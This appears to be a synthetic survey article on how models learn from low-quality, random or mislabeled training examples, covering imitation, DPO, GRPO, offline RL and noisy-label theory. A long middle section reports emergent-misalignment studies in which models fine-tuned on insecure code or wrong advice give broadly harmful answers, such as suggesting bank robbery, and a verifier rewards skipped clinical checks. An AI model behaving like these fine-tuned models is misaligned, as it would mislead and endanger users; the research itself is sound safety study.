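# What models learn about intended behavior from low-quality or random examples

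## Kinds of bad example and the ways models are trained on them

Machine learning models get much of their behavior from examples. Engineers collect examples of a task, such as answering questions, steering a robot or writing software, and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs fit them by some chosen measure. Many of these examples are poor. Some come from tired or mistaken people, others from cheaper models, and a few from scripts that pick an answer without regard to the question. Researchers in several fields have asked whether such examples can still move a model toward its intended behavior, meaning what its trainers want it to do, whether or not any example shows it. Researchers in different fields worked largely separately, and their answers differ.

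### One task, five bad data sets

Suppose the trainers want a language model to answer medical questions, such as how likely a patient is to have a disease after testing positive for it. The disease affects 1 percent of patients, and the test detects 90 percent of the sick but gives a false alarm for 9 percent of the healthy. Of 1,000 patients, 10 are sick and 9 of those test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy patients also test positive. The patient's chance of having the disease is therefore 9 in 98, or roughly 9 percent.

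The first bad data set contains random answers. A script picks a random number between 0 and 100 for the question above and a random option for each multiple-choice question.

A weaker model wrote the second answer. It handles easy questions well and occasionally gets this one right. Such answers are common in practice because they cost little to produce.

In the third, every answer is correct, but some of the labels have been flipped from "right" to "wrong". For example, the data includes the correct answer "9 percent" with the label "wrong".

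The fourth kind is rejected answers, each marked as the worse of two or as a failed attempt. Trainers often make these on purpose. In *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2024) took questions from medical board exams and picked the rejected answer at random from the incorrect options. For summaries of hospital notes, they used the output of an older, smaller model as the rejected answer. In *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), the developers asked GPT-4o for a "marginally wrong" version of a good answer, with the type of fault drawn at random from a list of twelve, including logical flaws, factual inaccuracy, wordiness and bad spelling.

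People wrote the fifth data set, and it contains typical human mistakes. Many clinicians would answer "90 percent" to the question above because they confuse the test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) with the chance that a patient who tests positive is sick. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that clinicians often confuse the two and reach the correct figure in only 10 percent of cases when the numbers are given as conditional probabilities. Clinicians also tend to overestimate the chance of disease. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul did so in all six clinical scenarios, and *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports the same tendency among resident physicians,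 attending physicians and nurse practitioners.

### Bad examples and bad labels

An example is a prompt with a response. A label is a judgment of that response, such as "right", "worse than the other one" or a score. Research on poor training data often calls faults in either one "noise", but the two kinds of fault need separate treatment.

The flipped data set has sound examples with bad labels, whereas the rejected answers are bad examples with accurate labels. This gives the rejected answers an advantage over the random answers, even when the wording is identical. If "40 percent" is the wrong answer to a question, labeling it as wrong gives the model accurate information, while presenting it as a good answer gives the model false information.

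A wrong entry in a dataset can be a bad example or a bad label, depending on how trainers use it. MedCalc-Bench is a public collection of patient notes, each with a question that asks for a medical risk score. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract the clinical facts from each note and scripts to compute the score. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the benchmark and judged at least 27 percent of the test labels likely to be wrong or impossible to compute. A wrong score is attached to a sound note, but when the score is impossible to compute, the fault may lie in the example itself, because the note lacks the facts the question needs. A wrong score becomes a bad example when trainers have a model copy it, and a bad label when they use it to grade the model's own attempts, because a correct attempt is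 then marked wrong.

### Four ways to train on such data

Imitation is the simplest method. Roboticists call it behavioral cloning, and people who train language models call it supervised fine-tuning. The trainers maximize the probability that the model gives to each example, or equivalently minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

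where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response in the data, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability of that response under a model with parameters $\theta$. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that this amounts to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the examples and the model's output. A model that fits perfectly therefore reproduces the mixture in its data. If 60 percent of the clinicians wrote "90 percent", the model gives that answer about 60 percent of the time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, object to exactly this: trainers may want a model to know of a misconception that half of all people hold, but they do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. The formula also has no place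 for a label. Trainers who have labels must apply them beforehand, by dropping or reweighting examples.

Preference pairs bring the label into the training. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The usual assumption about where the verdicts come from is the Bradley-Terry model,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

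in which $r$ is a hidden reward, the worth of a response to the judge, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73 percent chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 percent. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward function to the pairs and then trains the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage.

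Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward function. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to the penalized problem, in which the best model's probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. They solved that expression for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. A normalizing term that nobody can compute in practice is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the loss depends on the language model alone:

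$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability of response $y$ to the reference model's.

Each training step pushes the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one, most strongly on pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order.

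Reinforcement learning with a verifier needs no written examples at all. The model samples a group of $G$ attempts at one question, and a verifier (a program, model or person) marks each attempt $r_i = 1$ for right or $r_i = 0$ for wrong. In the most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, each attempt then gets an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

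*OR Else* (2026) explains that training makes attempts scoring above the group average more probable and those scoring below it less probable. If two of eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, the model learns nothing from that question. The low-quality examples here are the model's own failed attempts. Bad labels are the verifier's mistakes, which can be false positives (wrong attempts marked right) or false negatives (right attempts marked wrong).

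Medical exam questions suit this method because a program can compare the chosen option with an answer key, as *Med-RLVR* (2025) does. But an accurate mark may not measure the intended behavior. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a medication decision that is sound only if the model first checked kidney function and allergies. A verifier that scores only the final choice gives full marks to a model that skipped those checks and guessed correctly.

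Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed record of what somebody did and what came of it. Each entry has four parts $(s, a, r, s')$: the state, the action taken in it, the reward that followed, and the next state. The aim is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total reward over time, and the learner may not try anything out along the way. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use medicine as an example. States hold symptoms and test results, actions are tests and treatments, and the data come from the histories of real patients, since no hospital would let a half-trained program experiment on the sick. Many of these methods estimate the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of an action by requiring that, on average over the possible next states,

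$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum ranges over what the doctor could have done next, whatever the doctor in fact did. A poor treatment thus enters the calculation as an action with a known bad result. The record must have adequate coverage, however: it has to include the situations and actions that good behavior would meet.

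### Random and systematic error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in labels. An error is random if, among responses of the same true quality, it does not depend on the question or the response. Flipping a randomly chosen fifth of the labels produces random errors. So does flipping 30 percent of the "right" labels and 10 percent of the "wrong" ones, as long as nothing else about the response affects the odds. An error is systematic if it depends on some further feature of the question or the response. For example, a verifier makes a systematic error if it accepts "9 percent" but rejects "0.09", or if it passes any answer containing a certain keyword.

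A model can learn to trigger or avoid a verifier's systematic errors, but not its random ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) center their survey of faulty verifiers, *Checking the Checkers*, on this practical difference. The error rates of a verifier that fails randomly also stay fixed during training, whereas those of one that fails systematically can shift as the model's behavior changes.

Errors in examples can also be random or systematic. Numbers drawn at random vary without a pattern. The clinicians repeatedly answer "90 percent," and their answer rises and falls with the test's sensitivity, so a model can learn the rule behind it. A weaker model's answers probably contain both kinds of error, with some slips that vary between samples and some misunderstandings that recur.

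A random example can be correctly labeled. Savage and colleagues, for instance, picked a wrong exam option at random and correctly marked it as rejected.

### When data carry information about an intention

Data carry information about intended behavior if they would have been different had the trainers wanted something else. Let $I$ and $I'$ be two behaviors the trainers might want. A data set $D$ helps to decide between them only if $P(D \mid I) \neq P(D \mid I')$. Zeng and colleagues take a related approach, treating both written responses and preference labels as choices that depend on a hidden reward.

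The random answers fail this test because the script would have drawn the same numbers whatever the trainers wanted. But somebody chose the questions, so they may pass. A model can learn from them that the subject is medicine and that the answer should be a number.

Flipped labels carry information about the intended behavior unless the flip rate is exactly one half, because then a label has no connection with the truth. Above one half, they are informative again because the opposite label is more likely to be correct. A rejected exam option carries a little information, because ruling out one wrong answer among five raises the chance of each remaining option from 20 to 25 percent. The weaker model's answers are usually informative because its developers trained it to be right, and a model built for another purpose would have answered differently.

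The clinicians' answers help distinguish some intentions but not others. They carry information about the task, because the clinicians would have written something else if the trainers had asked for a treatment plan. But a clinician who misjudges the chance of disease and one who correctly reports the test's sensitivity both write "90 percent," so that answer alone isn't enough to tell which quantity the clinician meant to give.

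Under the Bradley-Terry model, no number of preference pairs can show whether both answers to a prompt were excellent or both were terrible. Rafailov and colleagues state the reason as a lemma: adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged.

A training method can also fail to use information in the data, or teach the model the opposite. Training a model to imitate the rejected exam answers makes it more likely to give answers that the trainers knew were wrong.

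### Six views and four questions

Researchers in different fields view low-quality or random examples in six ways. In imitation learning, the common view is that bad examples teach bad behavior, because a model that copies its data also copies the faults. One view from research on noisy labels is that random errors cancel out over many examples, leaving the correct pattern. In preference learning, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can learn from the difference between a better and a worse response, even when both are poor. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, including Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, consider poor behavior informative when the data includes its outcomes. Some work on fine-tuning language models suggests that a model learns the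 form of an example, such as its layout and tone, more than its content. Researchers who infer human preferences from behavior treat people's mistakes as evidence of what those people want.

These views differ on whether the errors follow a pattern that a model could learn, whether the trainers can tell the model which examples are bad, and how much of the result depends on what the model already knew. They also differ on whether anyone can separate human errors from human values, since both can be observed only in what people say and do.

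## The view that bad examples teach bad behavior

Many people who train models by imitation treat bad examples as contamination that trainers should find and discard. They support this view with a short mathematical argument and with reports, which began in 2025, that bad examples on one topic can damage a model's behavior on topics the examples don't cover.

### Imitation reproduces the mixture

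Suppose a share $e$ of the training answers comes from a bad source and the rest from a good one. The answers to a prompt $x$ then follow the distribution

$$p(y \mid x) = (1-e)\,\pi_{\text{good}}(y \mid x) + e\,\pi_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x).$$

Imitation minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model's output. If a fraction $e$ of the examples come from a bad policy and the rest from a good one, the best-fitting model is therefore $(1-e)$ times the good policy plus $e$ times the bad one. If all the answers come from a weaker model, the best fit is the weaker model.

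More data from a bad demonstrator doesn't help, because the model learns to copy that demonstrator more closely. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves for some classes of problem that the gap between the copy and the demonstrator shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The paper has to assume separately that the demonstrator was nearly optimal.

The share of bad examples can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) represents this with mixture weights that depend on the situation. The error rate can therefore be low overall but high for some kinds of prompt. Suppose 10 percent of the answers in a medical dataset are bad, and all the bad answers are about children's doses. If a fifth of the questions are about children's doses, the model will get half of them wrong.

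Long tasks can make the problem worse. If nine in ten demonstrators perform a ten-step task perfectly and the tenth errs at every step, 90 percent of the demonstrations are flawless. But if the errors leave no trace in the robot's input, the robot cannot tell which demonstrator it is copying, and it takes the bad action with probability 0.1 at each step. It then completes all ten steps without error only $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of the time. This is less of a problem for a language model, because its input includes the words it has already written, so an answer that starts carefully will probably continue carefully.

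Results from robotics support filtering. *Learning from the Best* (2026) scored demonstrations by how smooth the motion was. For one task, keeping only 50 of 300 demonstrations raised the success rate by 16 percent. Using a second measure improved a real robot's block-pushing by 20 percent with half the data. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a similar result from RoboMimic, a study with demonstrations from several people of mixed skill, where removing the worst demonstrations significantly improved the robot's policy.

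Some methods try to recover the good policy without knowing which examples are bad, but they need an extra assumption because the data alone doesn't show which examples the trainers wanted. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020), for example, assumes that more than half of the data comes from the expert.

### Damage outside the training topic

The mixture formula only covers prompts like those in the data. It predicts that a model trained on bad car advice will give bad car advice, but not how the model will respond when someone asks about politics.

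In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that such a model can change much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain. The rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

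In June 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that the effect also occurs outside code. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked them 44 questions from outside the training data. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

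Training on any of the sets of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The sets of wrong advice had similar effects, all larger than that of insecure code. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance was asked for ten quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of that difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

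A model can become misaligned without being shown bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only a score for each of its own attempts, yet it became broadly misaligned in many of the domains.

### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining, when a language model learns to imitate many kinds of author, including villains and satirists. Some of these are more likely than a careful assistant to give wrong advice, so fine-tuning on wrong advice can reduce the loss by making the model write more like them. Those authors also behave badly on other subjects, so the model's behavior changes there too.

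The evidence could build up quickly. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the author is careful rather than malicious, and that a malicious author is three times as likely as a careful one to write each wrong answer. After seven wrong answers, the odds are better than 2 to 1 that the author is malicious. The training set has 6,000 wrong answers. Training could push the model in the same direction, though it does not carry out this calculation.

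Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice. One feature that became much more active was the "toxic persona" feature, which they named for the ordinary text that most activated it, mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. The written reasoning of some reasoning models also included references to a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

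Nadaf tested whether the character exists before the bad training begins. He fed the same text to an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model twice, describing the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the directions in which its internal activity differed. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking those directions. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5 percent. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. The block may have prevented it from learning to give bad advice at all, so the experiment cannot show that the character's only role is to extend the bad behavior to new topics.

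Other evidence counts against the idea that bad examples teach a single malicious character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96 percent of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned description, although they too gave many harmful answers.

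Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any bad training, they measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the model's internal representation. After the training, answers to closer prompts tended to be more "evil", with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Rewriting advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. A wholesale change of character should not depend so much on format. When Li and colleagues instead used a prompt to produce an evil character, its evilness showed no trend with distance.

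The two explanations may be compatible if a model learns different characters for different contexts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained behaviors under a prompt that gave the model a role, such as "Competitor". In some runs, they first taught the model to respond under that prompt as it would without it. This step made the behavior spread further beyond the role in all nine conditions. On this evidence, bad examples affect behavior most widely when the model gives them in its usual voice.

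### Diluting and reversing the damage

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75 percent were insecure. So misalignment beyond the training topic doesn't grow in proportion to $e$, whereas errors on the topic itself do under the mixture formula. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 percent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

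A model can also score zero for misalignment because the test questions don't resemble the harmful examples it was trained on. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found almost no misalignment in GPT-4o on the usual questions, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples, 22.3 percent of answers were misaligned with insecure code making up only a fifth of the data. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model always answered "I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

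Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data may help even less when models are trained on bad advice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that doing so slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but never eliminated it.

Fine-tuning on good data afterwards works faster. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps, using fewer than 150 examples, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the figure to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Some other bad behaviors had not fully disappeared after 180 steps. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned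 GPT-4o on 10,000 good examples and still found misalignment in 0.41 percent of answers when the prompt resembled the coding data. This was about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts, though both were very low.

### Which bad examples do the harm

All of these experiments treated the bad examples as interchangeable. In September 2026 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, asked whether some do more harm than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on the OpenAI team's wrong advice about cars, careers and education. They estimated how much each example $z_m$ contributed to misaligned answers with an influence function:

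$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_m).$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behavior of interest, $w_m$ is the weight of the example in training, and $\ell(z_m)$ is the model's loss on it. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when one example gains weight. Calculating it exactly would take too much compute, so they approximated it. An example scores high if learning from it moves the parameters in the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely.

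The influence scores were checked by retraining the model on different selections of the career advice, with 12 runs for each. Training on the full set gave a misalignment rate of about 45 percent, and removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. A filter that catches only the mildest bad advice could therefore make a model more misaligned by increasing the proportion of worse advice in the training data.

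Training on small selections produced larger differences. Models trained on the most influential tenth of the examples had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and those trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. Even a random 5 percent of the data, roughly 300 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than the full set. Most of the low-influence selections still misaligned the model. Part of the difference came from how well the models learned the task of giving bad career advice, since those trained on the least influential fifth also gave such advice less often.

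The highest-scoring career examples tend to be absurd. One tells a jobseeker to explain a three-year gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. Another recommends a typewriting certificate as a way into the technology industry. Many of the lowest-scoring examples are just poor advice, such as a beginners' course for a software engineer with 14 years of experience. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that subtle errors did slightly more harm, but that comparison used whole data sets and left out absurd answers.

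Paulo and colleagues did not find a convincing explanation for the differences. Overconfidence and clear wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these traits changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence score. The ranking of examples by influence also depended on the model. For career and education advice, the rankings were partly reversed between some pairs of models. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise reports that examples within one category of bad data differ in how much harm they do.

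In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each word in bad medical advice by how much more likely the bad training had made it. In a Llama model, the high-scoring words included few medical terms and many expressions of unjustified certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". When they trained a small new model to ignore the top-scoring 40 percent of words, misalignment fell from 8.6 percent to 0.4 percent. Ignoring a random 40 percent left it at 8.0 percent. The procedure also worked on a Qwen model, but there the apparent role of confident wording mostly disappeared after they accounted for word rarity. The result is preliminary because they used very small models and trained only one for each condition.

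### Harmless variants of the same data

The claim that bad examples teach bad behavior is too simple, because changing the context of the examples can remove most of their wider effect. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly request it, for instance to teach a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard evaluation questions. Inoculation prompting builds on this finding by requesting the bad behavior during training and dropping the request afterwards.

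The faults in the code were identical, so they cannot explain the difference on their own. Betley and colleagues propose that a helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but only a malicious or careless one would slip it into a customer's program. If they are right, the wider damage depends on what the examples suggest about their author's intentions.

Other results make this contrast less clear. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the classroom experiment with GPT-4.1 and found misalignment in 7.1 percent of answers when the test question also mentioned preparing class materials. In Nadaf's smaller model, the classroom version if anything produced more misaligned answers than the original insecure code (4.5 to 8.0 percent, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent). Li and colleagues point out that training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder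 solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. Perhaps a model associates odd tastes with a contrary character, but the result fits poorly with the idea that only malicious intent matters.

Most bad examples in real data sets are honest mistakes, and the evidence that these cause wider damage is weak. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human work, including vulnerable functions from public software and poor solutions to mathematics problems. After they excluded versions that had become incoherent, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. They did not rule out a stronger effect from human data that is more clearly malicious.

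The mixture formula still applies to honest mistakes. A model trained on the clinicians' answers from the previous section would learn to say "90 percent" about as often as they do, but these results give little reason to expect that it would also recommend robbing a bank. The case for strict filtering is therefore strong when trainers have a model imitate unlabeled examples and want it to avoid the errors in them. The further risk of emergent misalignment is best established for wrong answers that someone wrote on purpose and presented as sincere help.

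## The view that random errors cancel out

A model that copies a mixture of good and bad answers errs as often as the mixture does only if it samples answers in the proportions it has learned. If it always gives the most probable answer, errors spread across enough different wrong answers may never appear in its output. Since the 1980s, researchers on noisy labels have developed this idea into a theory of how much random error a learner can tolerate. Recent experiments on language models only partly support the theory.

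### Voting and averaging

Suppose the right answer to a question appears in 60 percent of the training examples, and eight wrong answers appear in 5 percent each. A model that has learned these shares exactly and samples from them is wrong 40 percent of the time. If it always picks the most likely answer instead, it is never wrong, because the right answer is twelve times as common as any wrong one. Most language models have a "temperature" setting, $T$, that can give results between these two by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability rises from 60 to about 95 percent.

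A model that picks the likeliest answer can be right even when most of its examples are wrong. If the right answer appears in 30 percent of the examples and fourteen wrong answers appear in 5 percent each, the right answer is still the likeliest. But if 40 percent of the examples share one wrong answer and 30 percent are right, a model that picks the likeliest answer is always wrong, while a model that samples is right 30 percent of the time. The clinicians who misread the disease test may be an example. If "90 percent" was their most common answer, a model that picks the likeliest answer would make that mistake every time.

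Random errors can also fail to cancel out if the model averages the answers instead of choosing the most common one. Suppose 60 percent of the answers to the disease question are the correct 9 percent, and the rest are random numbers between 0 and 100. The most common answer is 9, but the average is about 25, because the random numbers average 50. A model trained to predict a number by minimizing squared error would learn the average.

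Few training sets contain the same question many times, so the model has to pool evidence from similar questions. A large model may instead memorize the individual wrong answers. Random errors therefore cancel out only to the extent that the model learns a rule that many examples share.

Scattered errors also make a faulty answer key less harmful in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the model's own most common answer to each question as the key. At the start of training, only 37 percent of the keys were right, but 92 percent of the marks were correct because wrong attempts rarely matched a wrong key and so were usually still marked wrong.

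### Classical results on noisy labels

Angluin and Laird gave the idea a mathematical form in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). They considered a learner that has to find a rule for sorting cases into two classes when somebody has flipped each label at random with probability $e$. The true rule disagrees with the labels at rate $e$. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of the cases disagrees with them at the rate

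$$(1-d)\,e + d\,(1-e) = e + d\,(1-2e).$$

As long as the fraction of labels flipped, $e$, is below one half, a wrong rule disagrees with more labels than the true rule does, so the true rule has the fewest disagreements, given enough examples. With 20 percent of labels flipped, a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the cases disagrees with 26 percent of the labels, compared with 20 percent for the true rule. This gap is proportional to $1-2e$, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$. Learning from labels with 20 percent flipped therefore takes about 2.8 times as many examples as learning from clean labels, and with 40 percent flipped it takes 25 times as many.

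In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues let the two classes have different flip rates. They also used a method called loss correction, which changes the training loss so that its average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) that ordinary neural networks can withstand large amounts of random error without any correction. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network still classified more than 90 percent of test images correctly when trained on 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. Because a random label is right a tenth of the time, the network needed the correct digit to lead by only one percentage point, with about 10.9 percent of the labels compared with about 9.9 percent for each wrong digit.

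Their experiment was unusually favorable, however, because they kept all the correct examples and added errors to them. In real data sets, errors usually replace correct labels. Language models have since tolerated errors less consistently, with results that vary by model, training method and how the errors are grouped.

### Correcting for flipped preferences

In preference data, a flip swaps the chosen and rejected responses. If judges prefer the better response with probability $P$ and a share $e$ of the verdicts is then flipped at random, the better response carries the "chosen" label with probability

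$$(1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P.$$

If $e$ is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses, but by a smaller margin. On clean data, a reward difference of 3 gives the better response a 95 percent chance of winning. Flipping 20 percent of the labels lowers that chance to 77 percent, which is what a reward difference of only 1.2 would produce on clean data. A model trained with DPO would therefore learn to rank the responses correctly but prefer the better one too weakly.

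Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied loss correction to this problem. Let $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ be the DPO loss when $a$ is the chosen response and $b$ the rejected one. Their corrected loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - e\,\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2e}.$$

To see why it works, suppose the correct label would put response $A$ above response $B$. With probability $1-e$ the data show this order, and with probability $e$ they show the reverse. The average of the corrected loss over the two possibilities is

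$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)\mathcal{L}(A,B) - e\,\mathcal{L}(B,A)\big] + e\big[(1-e)\mathcal{L}(B,A) - e\,\mathcal{L}(A,B)\big]}{1-2e}.$$

The two $\mathcal{L}(B,A)$ terms cancel, leaving $\mathcal{L}(A,B)$ multiplied by $\big((1-e)^2 - e^2\big)/(1-2e)$, which equals 1. The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean data, meaning that it equals that loss on average.

At $e = 0.5$ the denominator is zero, and no other formula would work because the labels carry no information. When $e$ is close to 0.5, the correction still works on average but magnifies chance variation. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the formula becomes $3\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - 2\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})$, so each flipped pair pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction, and the model needs many pairs to average this out. For a simplified class of models,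 Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound in which the data requirement grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, as in the classical theory.

The researchers tested the corrected loss by training a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to complete film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier provided the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40 percent of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, reviews from ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the classifier, while reviews from the corrected loss averaged 0.99, as did those from DPO trained on clean pairs. This was an easy test, because the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores and knew the flip rate. With real data, trainers have to estimate the rate or try several values.

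Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, proposed a successor that needs only an upper limit on the flip rate. Write $\Delta$ for the difference $h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$ that appears in the DPO loss, and let $a = e/(1-e)$. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\Delta) + a}{\exp(\Delta) + 1}.$$

Apart from a constant, this newer loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label, allowing for flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered and rejected it because its average differs from the clean loss. It can still have the same minimum as the clean loss, and it behaves better on individual pairs. Ordinary DPO changes the model most strongly on pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label, which include many flipped pairs. With the newer loss, that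 effect shrinks toward zero as the disagreement becomes very large.

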